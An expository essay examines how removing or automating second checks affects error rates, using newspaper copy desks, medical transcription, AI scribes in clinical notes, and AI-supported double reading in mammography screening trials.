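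For the print edition, editors then read proofs of the pages. Jason Bailey, who joined the desk in 2016, told The Ringer (2020) that they still caught things "all the time", even though three people had already read each story. So the extra reading had some value, but nobody recorded how many errors it found or how serious they were.

As an example of what a fresh reader could add, the public editor cites a feature meant to convey the mood of the country through portraits of 11 people. No one pointed out that ten of them were men until the feature had reached the copy desk.

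The paper's leaders had several reasons for the change. An internal report had criticized "low-value line-editing", and one journalist quoted in it compared a story to a fire hydrant that no passing dog could leave alone. Joe Kahn, the managing editor, told Poynter (2017) that the copy desk's routines dated from a time when editors wrote headlines and trimmed stories at fixed hours to fit a printed page. He said repeated tests had shown that the paper could keep its standard of editing without duplicate work, but he gave no results. Dean Baquet, the executive editor, wanted more than one person to read each story, but not three or four, and planned to spend the savings on reporters and other journalists.

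Baquet denied that money was the main motive. Splinter's *The Question Too Hot for Dean Baquet to Answer* quotes him saying that the paper was mostly shifting resources and would end up with a newsroom almost the same size. Bailey thought the aims were to save money and to publish faster, because Google favoured whichever outlet posted a story first. Although he had worked on the desk, he also thought it had been somewhat overstaffed.

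The copy editors had to apply for the merged editing jobs. In a protest letter that appears in the NewsGuild of New York's *Copy Editors Stand Up to the New York Times*, they objected that they alone had to be reassessed as a group. According to a memo published by Poynter (2017), more than 100 editors applied, mainly but not only from the copy desk, and most of them got new positions. The Ringer reports that 32 copy editors took buyouts and the paper laid off one more. That was about a third of the desk; the copy editors had feared losing half. But more checking was lost than the number of departures suggests, because the editors who stayed now had other work to do.

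Under the new system, a backfielder edits the story and passes it to a second editor on the same desk, who may have no copy-editing experience. When speed mattered, Bailey sometimes asked a colleague to look over his shoulder while he edited. This met the paper's rule that more than one person must see each article, much as the Sydney nurses' primed checks supplied the second signature the hospital required. But looking over his shoulder was a poor substitute for an independent check, because the colleague saw each decision as Bailey made it and had no time to read the story from the beginning.

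Even a second editor who reads alone may know too much about a story to notice its gaps. David Sullivan, an editor in Philadelphia, told Poynter that the old copy editor came to a story knowing nothing about how it had been put together or what compromises had gone into it, and so could spot holes and unstated assumptions. An editor who has sat through the desk's discussions of a story is more likely to share the reporter's assumptions, which probably lowers the conditional detection rate of the second reading.

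### Did the Times make more mistakes?

Mike Abrams, the Times's senior editor for editing standards, conceded to The Ringer that losing the copy desks had "diminished our quality control capabilities". He thought the paper had gained enough elsewhere to justify the loss. No one in the article gave a count of errors before and after the change.

The public evidence is mostly a list of mistakes. In September 2019 an anonymous appellate lawyer opened a Twitter account, Typos of the New York Times, because he thought he was seeing more errors in the paper. Within 11 months he had posted more than 20,000 tweets, many about missing periods, subject-verb disagreement and similar errors. One of his favourite catches was a subheading about "Prime Minister Justice Trudeau". He believed the paper's copy had suffered a "massive decline", and Bailey said he was almost always right about individual errors.

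Every error the lawyer posted could be real without the paper having declined. The Times publishes hundreds of articles a day, and Abrams said that it produces as many words each week as the complete works of Shakespeare, roughly 900,000. If one error got through in every 5,000 words, a determined reader could post about 25 a day, whether the rate before 2017 had been twice as high or half as high. The lawyer started two years after the copy desk closed, so he had no earlier record to compare with. He did not keep a tally, and he moved from obscure sections to prominent ones because they attracted more followers. Margaret Sullivan, a former public editor of the Times, said that she didn't know whether typos had really become more common.

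Printed pages from 2016 and 2018 survive, so researchers could still compare the errors per 10,000 words in each year. They could draw a random sample from each year, have the same two proofreaders independently read both samples, and use Pólya's method to estimate how many errors both missed. The proofreaders would probably guess the year from the news, so the comparison would not be fully blind, but it would be much better than a list. It would measure only errors visible on the page, and a sample of sources would have to check the facts.

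A modest loss of checking could greatly increase the number of published errors. The Ringer's copy chief remarked that it takes more skill to remove 98% of the typos from a manuscript than to find the 2% that are left. Those figures were only illustrative, but if an editing system's detection rate fell from 98% to 96%, twice as many errors would be published.

Cutting copy editors would also prevent some errors, because they introduce errors too, as Foisie's superiors had complained. A writer for Poynter (2017) remembers one who wanted to change a zoo chimpanzee's number from 00001 to 1, which would have spoiled a detail the reporter had got right. Bailey asked the lawyer to stop tagging reporters, since many of the small mistakes he blamed on them had come in during editing. Such errors probably didn't outnumber the ones the Times's copy desk removed, but nobody has counted them either.

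### Readers as unpaid checkers

The Times abolished its public editor post in the same year as its copy desk. Arthur Sulzberger, the publisher, argued that readers on social media now served as a more vigilant watchdog than any one person could be. Readers have also taken over some of the work of catching typos, though Sulzberger was not referring to that. The lawyer estimated that the paper quickly fixed 60 to 70% of the errors he flagged, and Bailey sent colleagues a memo about the most common ones.

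But readers can only find errors that have already been published. By the time the paper fixes a mistake, other people will have seen it, and the print edition may have gone to press. Readers also find a particular sort of error. The lawyer said that he did not really read the articles, only looked at the sentences, and that he rarely caught factual mistakes because "I don't know that many facts". The copy desk's more valuable catches were of other problems, such as libel. The head of the desk at the Baltimore Sun told Stepp that a copy editor had stopped a libellous story after a veteran reporter and an assigning editor had both let it through. A reader could have noticed the libel only after publication, when the paper could already be sued.

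Other newsrooms have closed their copy desks since. The Texas Tribune, a nonprofit news site, laid off 11 people in August 2023, including its entire copy desk (Lyons, 2023, *Elimination of copy desks signals industry reprioritization*). Some publishers have replaced proofreaders with AI. The editor Merrill Perlman makes much the same point as Sullivan did in 2017: "Everyone who touches a story now has a vested interest" (Center for Journalism Ethics, *As copy desks vanish, 'the stakes are higher' for newsrooms*).

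Research has not filled the gap. A recent survey of editors by Appelman and Hettinga, which the Association of American Universities describes, asked about burnout, workload and how respondents perceived the quality of their work, and found high job satisfaction. But editors' impressions of quality do not measure the error rate, and a survey of people who still edit leaves out those who lost their jobs.

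### NPR's target

In 2018, NPR, the American public radio network, tried to reduce its errors mainly by getting its journalists to take more care. It was posting about 100 corrections a month. Mark Memmott, the standards editor, called this unacceptable and set a target of halving monthly mistakes by October. The newsroom adopted a new system to meet it.

NPR posted 89 corrections in September, about the same as in July and August. October's total had already reached about 60 when NPR's public editor, Elizabeth Jensen, reported on the plan that month. Journalists were still misspelling names, giving people the wrong titles and miscalculating numbers, and they could have checked most of these details in moments. Memmott then planned training in fact-checking and set up an internal channel that showed staff every correction. Jensen thought NPR needed several more copy editors to read stories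 before publication, but it was hiring one.

Three months is a short trial, and a fall in corrections from about 100 to 89 could be chance. But if urging staff to be more accurate and giving them a new system had nearly halved the errors, corrections should have fallen further, unless staff had also become more willing to report their mistakes. The case does not show that more copy editors would have met the target, because NPR had not yet tried adding them. It also illustrates a problem with using corrections as a target, since a newsroom can meet it by admitting fewer errors.

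### Whether readers mind

An employer deciding whether to keep a copy desk may care more about whether readers notice errors than about how many there are. In 2011, Fred Vultee of Wayne State University tested whether readers notice, using 119 students. He chose eight news articles published online with little sign of traditional editing and copy-edited them himself, drawing on 25 years' experience. Each student read all eight, in a random mix of edited and original versions, and rated statements such as "There are a lot of mistakes in this story" on a seven-point scale (Poynter, 2012).

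The students rated the edited versions higher for professionalism, organisation, writing and value. According to the Journalist's Resource summary of the published study, the effect was stronger when Vultee left out journalism and communications students, so it does not depend on training in what to look for. The effect on value was less consistent. Women rated unedited articles as significantly less valuable than edited ones, but editing made practically no difference to men's ratings.

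Vultee could not be sure that nobody had edited the original articles, and told Poynter that "unedited" was "a concept rather than an observation". The experiment compared ordinary web copy with the same copy after one experienced editor had edited it, probably with more time than a newspaper would have allowed. It also measured only differences that readers could notice, so if Vultee had corrected a wrong but plausible figure, the students' ratings would presumably have stayed the same.

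Beede and Mulnix (2017), in *Grammar, spelling error rates persist in digital news*, found that basic errors were still common enough in digital news to study, though this doesn't show that errors had increased. They also found that the errors' influence on how credible readers considered the news was "not so straightforward".

The American Press Institute took Vultee's results to mean that copy-editing is good for business. But the students only said whether stories like these were worth paying for, and they did not have to pay. At the Times, subscriptions kept rising after the copy desk closed. Vultee himself wrote that managers who move money from editing to reporting are making "economically rational decisions". If readers mainly notice bad grammar, a publisher can keep them satisfied with much less checking than getting the facts right would take.

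## Checking handed back to the author: medical transcriptionists

When speech recognition software replaced medical transcriptionists, hospitals left doctors to correct their own dictated notes, and researchers counted the errors the doctors missed. No such count exists for reporters at the newspapers that cut copy editors and had reporters correct their own stories. Missed errors are also more serious in medical records, because other doctors may decide on a patient's treatment from the written record without hearing the dictation.

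### From typist to corrector

Under the old workflow, a doctor examined a patient or read a scan, then dictated a report into a recorder. A transcriptionist typed up the recording, fixed obvious slips and left a marked blank wherever the speech was unintelligible. The doctor then had to fill in the blanks, read the text and sign it.

*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) describes the two workflows that followed. In "back-end" speech recognition, software drafts a transcript from the recording, a transcriptionist corrects it, and the doctor reviews and signs it. In "front-end" speech recognition, the doctor dictates straight into the patient's record and corrects the software's text without a transcriptionist.

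In the back-end workflow, the software did the typing and transcriptionists became dedicated checkers who looked for its mistakes. They could still check the draft against the recording, as Hyde's proofreader checked a proof against the manuscript. In the front-end workflow, the doctor usually has to check the text from memory.

Speed gave hospitals a good reason to prefer the front-end version. At the hospitals Zhou and colleagues studied, transcriptionists took an average of 3 hours and 37 minutes to return their version, and doctors took another four and a half days on average to sign it. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Speech recognition errors surprise Canadian breast facility*, reports are often ready much sooner when radiologists correct their own.

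### When the corrector left

A hospital that goes straight from typed dictation to front-end software changes both how the text is produced and who checks it. A conference abstract by Momenin, Abdollahi Mofakham and colleagues (2012), *Voice Recognition vs Transcriptionist for Radiology Reporting and Progress in Report Quality*, comes closest to separating the two. The researchers took 100 chest X-ray reports by five radiologists from each of four arrangements:

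- a transcriptionist typed the dictation
- software drafted the report and a transcriptionist corrected it
- software drafted the report and the radiologist corrected it, three months after the software arrived
- the hospital had been using the software for two years

When a transcriptionist corrected the software's drafts, the error rate was slightly lower than it had been before the software. Once the radiologists had to correct their own reports, it was 2.5 times higher. (The abstract is unclear about which of the two earlier rates this refers to, but they were so close that it hardly matters.) After two years the rate was 1.5 times what it had been at three months, or almost four times the rate before the transcriptionists left.

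Software wrote the drafts both before and after the transcriptionists left, so the software alone cannot explain the jump. If nothing else changed, a 2.5-fold rise means the transcriptionists had been removing about 60% of the errors that the radiologists now let through. If the radiologists read more carefully once they were on their own, the transcriptionists must have been removing an even larger share.

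The further rise at two years is evidence against the expectation that authors become good checkers with practice. It made Momenin and colleagues doubt that the software was learning from corrections. The radiologists may also have read closely while the system was new and they distrusted it, then relaxed. The abstract gives ratios instead of error counts, so it is hard to judge how much of either rise was due to chance. With only five radiologists, one careless person could have had a large effect.

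Major errors were rare, appearing in two of the 100 reports at three months and in one at two years. Most of the other errors made the reports read strangely but were unlikely to change a patient's treatment.

Basma and colleagues found far more serious errors in breast-imaging reports discussed at meetings of cancer specialists in Toronto. In their study, which AHRQ PSNet's *Error rates in breast imaging reports* (2011) summarises, 23% of 308 reports made with speech recognition contained at least one major error, compared with 4% of 307 that a transcriptionist had typed and proofread. One report had "mammographic signs of malignancy" where the radiologist had said there were none, and another gave a measurement as 2.0 mm instead of 2.0 cm.

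This comparison is weaker evidence about the loss of the proofreader than it appears, because the software and the self-correction arrived together. The two sets of reports also came from different hospitals, but the same radiologists worked at both, so a difference in skill is an unlikely explanation for the gap. A different mix of scans doesn't explain it either, since the gap appeared in mammography (15% against 0%), breast MRI (35% against 7%) and interventional procedures (13% against 4%). But the study cannot show how many of the errors in the software's drafts a transcriptionist would have caught. Office staff had read the signed reports for overlooked errors during an earlier training period, and a count of the errors they found would have helped to answer that question.

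The radiologists had apparently been proofreading as the hospital required, and the result surprised them. AuntMinnieEurope adds that the major errors were spread fairly evenly across the team, so retraining one or two careless people would not have solved the problem.

A study at Aberdeen Royal Infirmary avoided the problem of comparing different hospitals by using reports from one week in 2002, when the infirmary used both methods. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, 4.8% of 1,160 speech-recognition reports contained errors, against 2.1% of 727 transcribed ones. None of the errors would have changed how doctors treated the patient, though 37 reports were unclear, including one that called a liver "empty-handed dense". Here too, the speech-recognition reports were also the self-corrected ones, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the software and self-correction.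 The hospital had also started using the software only the previous year.

### What doctors removed before signing

Zhou and colleagues collected 217 notes that 144 doctors had dictated in 2016 at two American health organisations, both of which used back-end speech recognition. They carefully transcribed each recording themselves, then counted the differences between their transcription and the software's draft, the transcriptionist's version and the signed note. They classed an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note.

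| Version of the note | Errors | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software's draft | 8,161 | 7.4 | 468 | 138 of 217 |
| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 0.4 | 41 | 32 of 217 |
| After the doctor signed | 328 | 0.3 | 21 | 17 of 217 |

The transcriptionists removed 94% of the errors in the drafts, and the doctors removed 29% of those that remained. For clinically significant errors, the shares were 91% and 49%. These are net figures, because correctors also add mistakes, as when a transcriptionist typed "we counseled hom". Most of the improvement came before the doctors saw the text, but someone who compares only the first and last rows could credit the doctors with nearly all of it.

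Doctors found 29% of the errors that remained after transcriptionists had removed the easy ones, so this figure is not their detection rate for uncorrected notes. A doctor reading the raw drafts would have come across "cereal high resolution anoscopy" and a patient "driving an Academy" instead of a Camry, and would surely have fixed many mistakes of that kind. The doctors may also have read less closely because they knew that a professional had already corrected the text.

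Without a transcriptionist, the doctors would have had to remove 96% of the errors themselves to produce equally clean notes. If they had removed only 29%, the signed notes would have contained more than 5 errors per 100 words. The share they would have removed is presumably between the two, but this study doesn't provide enough information to narrow the range. Momenin and colleagues' result suggests that doctors do worse alone than with a transcriptionist's help.

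The share of remaining errors that doctors removed also varied with the type of note, from 59% in office notes to 19% in operative notes and 16% in discharge summaries. The study gives two conflicting error counts for office notes after transcription, and the 59% is based on the one that agrees with its total. Doctors may have checked some types of note more carefully than others.

When signing a note, a doctor can also fix mistakes that the study did not count. The study compared notes with what the doctor had said, so a wrong dose did not count as an error if the doctor had dictated it. Doctors added information to 59 notes and deleted information from 37, and some of those changes may have corrected mistakes in the dictation.

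Still, 16 of the signed notes contained blanks that a transcriptionist had left for the doctor to fill in, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Blanks are easy to see, so these doctors probably hadn't read the whole note, though some may have read it and been unable to remember the word. In one order for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, the software's draft dropped the abbreviation for "as needed". Neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor restored it, so the signed note appeared to call for a dose every four hours whether or not the patient was in pain.

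### Why authors miss their own errors

Lack of time explains part of this. Zhou and colleagues note that doctors are under pressure to spend less time on paperwork and often review their notes only superficially. But authors also miss errors when they do read the text.

People normally use context to predict what comes next instead of reading letter by letter. Authors predict especially well because they already know what the sentence is meant to say. A missing "no" is easy to overlook because the author remembers saying it. The psychologists Meredyth Daneman and Murray Stainton tested the general idea in *The Generation Effect in Reading and Proofreading* (1993) by having students proofread their own essays and other people's. The students were worse at finding errors in their own.

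In a dictated report, unlike an essay, the software makes many of the mistakes. But the doctor still remembers the intended sentence, which makes errors harder to see, and speech recognition tends to replace the right words with other real words, which a spelling checker won't flag. A transcriptionist who hears "groin mass" on the recording and sees "grown mass" on the screen is much more likely to notice the error than the doctor. The doctor has seen the patient, however, so if the recording says "left" and the injury was on the right, only the doctor is likely to know.

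The University Hospital of Basel kept a second reader, whose corrections give some idea of what the first reader misses. Trainee radiologists dictated reports with speech recognition, went over the case with a senior colleague and corrected the text. A staff radiologist then proofread it. Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining*, tracked the staff radiologists' changes to 78,625 reports and found an average of 4.1 words added or deleted per report. The staff radiologists most often changed the words "one", "none", "left" and "right", each about once in every 9 to 14 reports.

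In German, "one" and "none" are "eine" and "keine", which sound alike, so the software can easily reverse a finding and still produce a grammatical sentence. Not every change corrected an error, since staff radiologists also added detail and reworded sentences to suit themselves. Trainees also wrote the reports, which may have needed more correction than those of experienced radiologists. But correcting a swapped "left" or a missing "k" is seldom a matter of taste, and the trainees had missed at least some of these errors when they corrected their own reports.

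### Notes that nobody dictated

These error rates are out of date. The most recent of the Boston and Colorado notes are from 2016, speech recognition has improved since then, and many doctors no longer dictate their notes. An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note from it. *For the record*, a review of the technology, points out that transcription only has to be faithful to what someone said, while writing a note takes judgment about what to include. A scribe can therefore leave out a symptom or describe an examination that never took place, and the note will still read fluently.

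A doctor who reviews such a draft is checking the software's writing rather than their own. But the doctor is often the only person who reads it before it enters the record, and may unconsciously fill a gap in the note from memory of the visit. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, could make this worse.

Doctors at the University of California, Davis, rated 356 drafts that an AI scribe wrote during a two-month trial in 2024 (Taylor, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). They reported omissions in 18% of the drafts, invented statements in 11.5% and misplaced or misattributed information in 9.3%. In 5.3% they found an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody corrected it, such as a wrong statement that the patient had diabetes. The doctors rated drafts of their own visits, so these figures include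 only the errors they noticed. They were also volunteers who knew they were supposed to look for errors.

A larger count from August 2026 did not rely on the doctors to notice errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. AI models searched the notes for errors, and other AI reviewers tried to refute each one. At least one error survived this process in 31.3% of the notes. Two clinicians then separately checked small samples of the surviving errors and upheld 32 of 33. In one telephone consultation, the doctor said that an examination was not possible, but the note recorded a physical examination and described the patient's rash.

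The 31.3% depends heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues gave the same AI reviewer a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of suspected errors it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of the notes in their test sample contained an error, depending on the standard. The scribes also had no access to a patient record, which would have supplied some of the names and dates they invented. Leaving out invented identities and dates lowers the main figure to 24.8%. None of these numbers shows that notes have got worse since 2016, when 7.8% of signed notes had a clinically significant error, because no human had checked the AI drafts yet and the researchers were counting different things.

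Doctors' own notes have errors too, so the fairest comparison is between AI scribes and people given the same visits. Researchers from the US Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five standardised visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters, who did not know who or what had written each note, scored the clinicians' notes higher in every case, UW Medicine reports. But the clinicians worked from recordings rather than between patients, so their notes may have been better than usual. The scores also measured overall quality rather than the number of errors.

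### How many errors clinicians catch

Hospitals that use AI scribes rely on doctors to correct the drafts before signing them. This works only if doctors can find the errors and actually read the notes. *From authoring to editing*, an October 2026 article about training doctors to use these tools, concludes that the published evidence establishes neither.

Records of edits are easy to collect but hard to interpret. In the Davis pilot, doctors left 14.9% of 960 notes entirely unedited. That could be harmless, since about two-thirds of the drafts that doctors rated had no reported problems. The variation between doctors is more worrying. On average, one changed 1.9% of the words and another changed 69.3%. Specialty and writing style must explain some of that range, but it would be surprising if all the doctors were reading equally closely.

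When doctors edit, they often correct clinical facts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 200 edited notes from the University of California, Irvine. Of 713 edited passages, 40.0% involved tests, procedures or other orders, 30.3% symptoms and 27.3% medication, while only 7.2% involved tone or how certain the note sounded. In one example, a clinician changed a dose of the epilepsy drug Keppra from "one pump" to 500 mg. But the researchers sampled only notes that someone had edited, and they did not count the errors doctors left in.

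In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, a 2025 study, six doctors worked from the same drafts, written by an AI tool that was not a scribe. An audit of 50 drafts found one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed it, and the least experienced left it in. This result is encouraging, but it rests on a single, fairly conspicuous error.

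The audit also found six omissions. When the same doctors wrote notes by hand, they left out the same items 58% of the time, which suggests that many of the omissions were unimportant. It also means a doctor's own habits may be a poor guide to what a draft is missing.

Doctors' edits may not improve a note much. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), an AI system held simulated first consultations and drafted notes for a supervising doctor, who often edited them. Independent evaluators found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care after the edits. Many of the edits only shortened the text, so this is weak evidence that the doctors missed errors. The evaluators may also not have been used to judging notes of this kind.

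Detection rates for omissions come from settings that differ from an ordinary clinic. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which clinicians found 50.4% of omissions with the source document beside them, and calls this an optimistic upper bound. A doctor signing a scribe's note between appointments usually has no source document open. The paper also cites a study in which twelve radiologists caught an average of 61.8% of missing words, with individual rates from 42% to 92%. Unlike a missing word, which often makes a sentence sound wrong, a missing symptom leaves no trace in the text.

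Zhou and colleagues' method would work for AI scribes too. Guo and colleagues already had the drafts and the final versions, so with recordings of the visits they could have counted the errors the doctors left in as well as the changes the doctors made.

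## Checking given to a machine: second readers of mammograms and cervical smears

Breast screening is a good place to study what happens when a machine takes over a checker's work. A missed cancer often comes to light within a few years, when the woman develops symptoms or attends her next screening, whereas a doctor may never learn that a signed note was wrong. Researchers have also run large randomised trials in breast screening.

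### How double reading works

In many European programmes, two people read every mammogram, or breast X-ray. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German version. Two radiologists independently read four images of each woman's breasts. If either sees something suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist in a consensus conference. If the group still has doubts, the programme recalls the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound scan. British programmes send disagreements to arbitration, in which a third reader or a panel decides.

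The second reader examines the same images afresh rather than correcting the first reader's report the way a copy editor corrects a story. This is much closer to an independent check than the Sydney nurses' primed checks were.

Sensitivity, the medical name for a detection rate, is the share of women with cancer whom the readers pick out. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom they clear. Small changes in specificity matter because so few of the women screened have cancer. If 6 women in 1,000 have it, a fall in specificity from 98% to 97% means recalling about ten more healthy women per 1,000, which is more than the number with cancer.

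An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. Interval cancers are the closest thing in screening to escaped errors, but not all of them are errors. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* puts them at around 30% of the cancers in screened women and gives three reasons for them: the cancer grew quickly and was not present at the screening, it was present but mammography could not show it, or the radiologist missed it. Only the last is a reader's mistake, so some interval cancers would occur even if readers made no mistakes. Some missed cancers also never become interval cancers, because they grow slowly and the next screening finds them.

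Double reading helps less than a single reader's detection rate would suggest. According to Cardiovascular Business' *Radiology*, it raises the number of cancers detected by 4 to 13%. Suppose that one reader finds 80 of every 100 cancers. The second reader then finds between 3 and 10 of the 20 that the first missed, or roughly 16 to 52%. That is far below 80%, because many of those 20 are very hard to see. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the German programme detected only about 70 to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, even with two readers.

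A programme therefore doubles its reading work to find a few more cancers, and experienced breast radiologists are scarce. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that European guidelines recommend double reading but that several countries struggle to sustain it.

### The older detection software

Computer-aided detection (CAD) was an earlier attempt to solve this problem. The software marked spots on a mammogram that resembled cancer, and a radiologist decided whether to investigate them. AI systems trained on far more images have since taken its place, but its history shows how much the result depends on what the software replaces.

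CADET II, a British trial led by Fiona Gilbert of the University of Aberdeen, tested whether one reader with the software could match two readers without it. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports that the trial randomly assigned 31,057 women at three English centres to double reading, single reading with software, or both, in the ratio 1:1:28. Nearly all the women therefore had the same images read both ways, by different readers.

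In this group of 28,204 women, the two methods together found 227 cancers. Double reading found 199 of them, and the single reader with software found 198. The recall rate was 3.4% for double reading and 3.9% for the single reader with software, so the software method would have recalled about 140 more women. Arbitration may explain part of that difference. NEJM Clinician notes that when the two readers disagreed, a third reader or a pair of readers made the decision and could overrule an unnecessary recall.

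The two methods found almost the same number of cancers, but not all the same ones. Both found 170, double reading found 29 others, and the single reader with software found 28 others. Double reading was better at finding distortions in the normal pattern of breast tissue, while the reader with software was better at finding asymmetric densities, which are areas that look denser in one breast than in the other. The software had marked every cancer that showed up as tiny calcium deposits, but only half of those that showed up as distortions. A programme that switched methods would have missed about as many cancers as before, but in different women.

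The 227 also excludes any cancer that both methods missed, so the apparent detection rates of about 87% are too high. Pólya's formula puts the number missed by both at 29 × 28 / 170, or about 5. If the usual figure of 30% applied to these women, far more than 5 of them must have developed interval cancers. Many of those cancers would have been invisible on the mammogram to any reader.

CADET II also had no group in which one person read the mammograms without software, so it could not measure how much the software contributed. American clinics provide that comparison, because radiologists there usually worked alone before adding the software. The US regulator approved the software in 1998, and the public insurer Medicare began paying more for its use in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using it on 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare patients.

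The results of computer-aided detection were disappointing. In 2007 a team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, found that the software produced more false positives without a statistically significant gain in sensitivity, according to AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* (2008). A larger comparison covered 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 American radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. Their sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and their specificity was 91.6% with it and 91.4% without. They found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations either way.

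These mammograms were not randomly assigned, and the women in the two groups differed in ethnicity and other ways, though the researchers adjusted for several of these differences. Among 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software, the odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high with it. But these radiologists typically used it for more than 90% of their examinations, so the few they read without it may have been unusual. Other evidence favored the software. Diagnostic Imaging's *Breast screening trial favors computer-aided detection* (2008) reported on an evaluation of nearly a quarter of a million mammograms in which one reader with software found a larger share of cancers than two readers.

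The British and American findings are hard to reconcile fully. If the software had added nothing in England, one reader should have found several per cent fewer cancers than two. American radiologists recalled about 9% of women, more than twice the English rate. One possible explanation is that they were already recalling many of the doubtful cases that software might mark. They may also have looked less carefully where the software marked nothing.

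### MASAI: one reader for most, two for the riskiest

The Swedish trial MASAI tested a more selective change, which kept the first reader for every woman and used AI to decide who needed a second. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the trial's final results in January 2026.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist then read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings. The researchers then tracked which women developed interval cancers before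 the next screening round or within two years.

| Outcome | AI support, one or two readers | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main purpose was to check that AI-supported screening was not much worse than double reading. The researchers decided in advance that it would pass if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so it passed, though the upper end was close to the limit. AusDoc's headline overstates the result by presenting the 12% as an established reduction. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, points out that it was not statistically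 significant. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI-supported screening and 93 with double reading, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but some of it may reflect overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused symptoms. The researchers could count only cancers that were eventually diagnosed, so they calculated sensitivity as the number found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Finding more cancers at screening therefore raises sensitivity, even if those cancers would never have harmed the woman. The AI group had about 75 more screen-detected cancers than the other group, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, some of the remaining 64 or so would probably have been found at the next screening, and others may have been overdiagnosed. The European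 panel thinks the benefit was mostly genuine, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

The extra detection does not seem to have come from recalling many more women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives recall rates of 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without among the first 80,033 participants, and a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both groups.

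Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% cut in reading work. The cut cannot exceed 50% as long as one person reads every image. If the 44% refers to the number of readings, the programme kept every first reading but dropped nearly nine-tenths of the second readings, so about 12% of women in the AI group still had two readers.

The remaining second readings went where they were most likely to be useful. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a Norwegian study, applied two versions of the same software to past mammograms. The older version, which MASAI used, gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected. If the Swedish mammograms were similar, second readers saw most of the visible cancers while looking at only about 12% of the examinations. A random selection of the same size would have included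 only about 12% of those cancers.

The software also gave the top score of 10 to 45.0% of the interval cancers, which the Norwegian radiologists had missed or could not have recognised. This share is far higher than chance would produce, so the software's misses must differ from the radiologists' to some extent. But the other 55.0% scored below 10, and under MASAI's rule only one radiologist would have read those mammograms.

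MASAI is therefore strong evidence for replacing most second readings, but not for removing radiologists. At least one radiologist read every image, and two read the riskiest ones. The software also pointed out suspicious areas to the first reader, so the trial cannot separate the effect of that help from the effect of choosing who got a second reader.

### The German study and other European evidence

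PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, is larger than MASAI but not randomised. It covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The 119 radiologists could choose whether to use viewing software with AI support for each examination. Every examination still had two human readers, so PRAIM mainly tested adding AI, as the American studies had tested adding the older software.

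The AI tagged examinations as "normal" when its confidence was high, and it also provided what the researchers call a safety net. The radiologist first read the examination without other help. If the radiologist then cleared an examination that the AI had rated highly suspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could accept or reject it. Because the alert came after the first judgment, it could not influence the radiologist's initial reading.

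The software showed 2,233 such alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, though the other radiologist might have flagged some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts pointed to cancers.

After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, while recall rates were 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. The adjustment matters a great deal, because the unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Some radiologists had read the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest, which left a larger share of the cancers in the comparison group. Correcting for this is reasonable, and the result held in several alternative analyses, but a randomised trial would not have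 needed such a large correction. Several of the researchers also worked for Vara, which makes the software.

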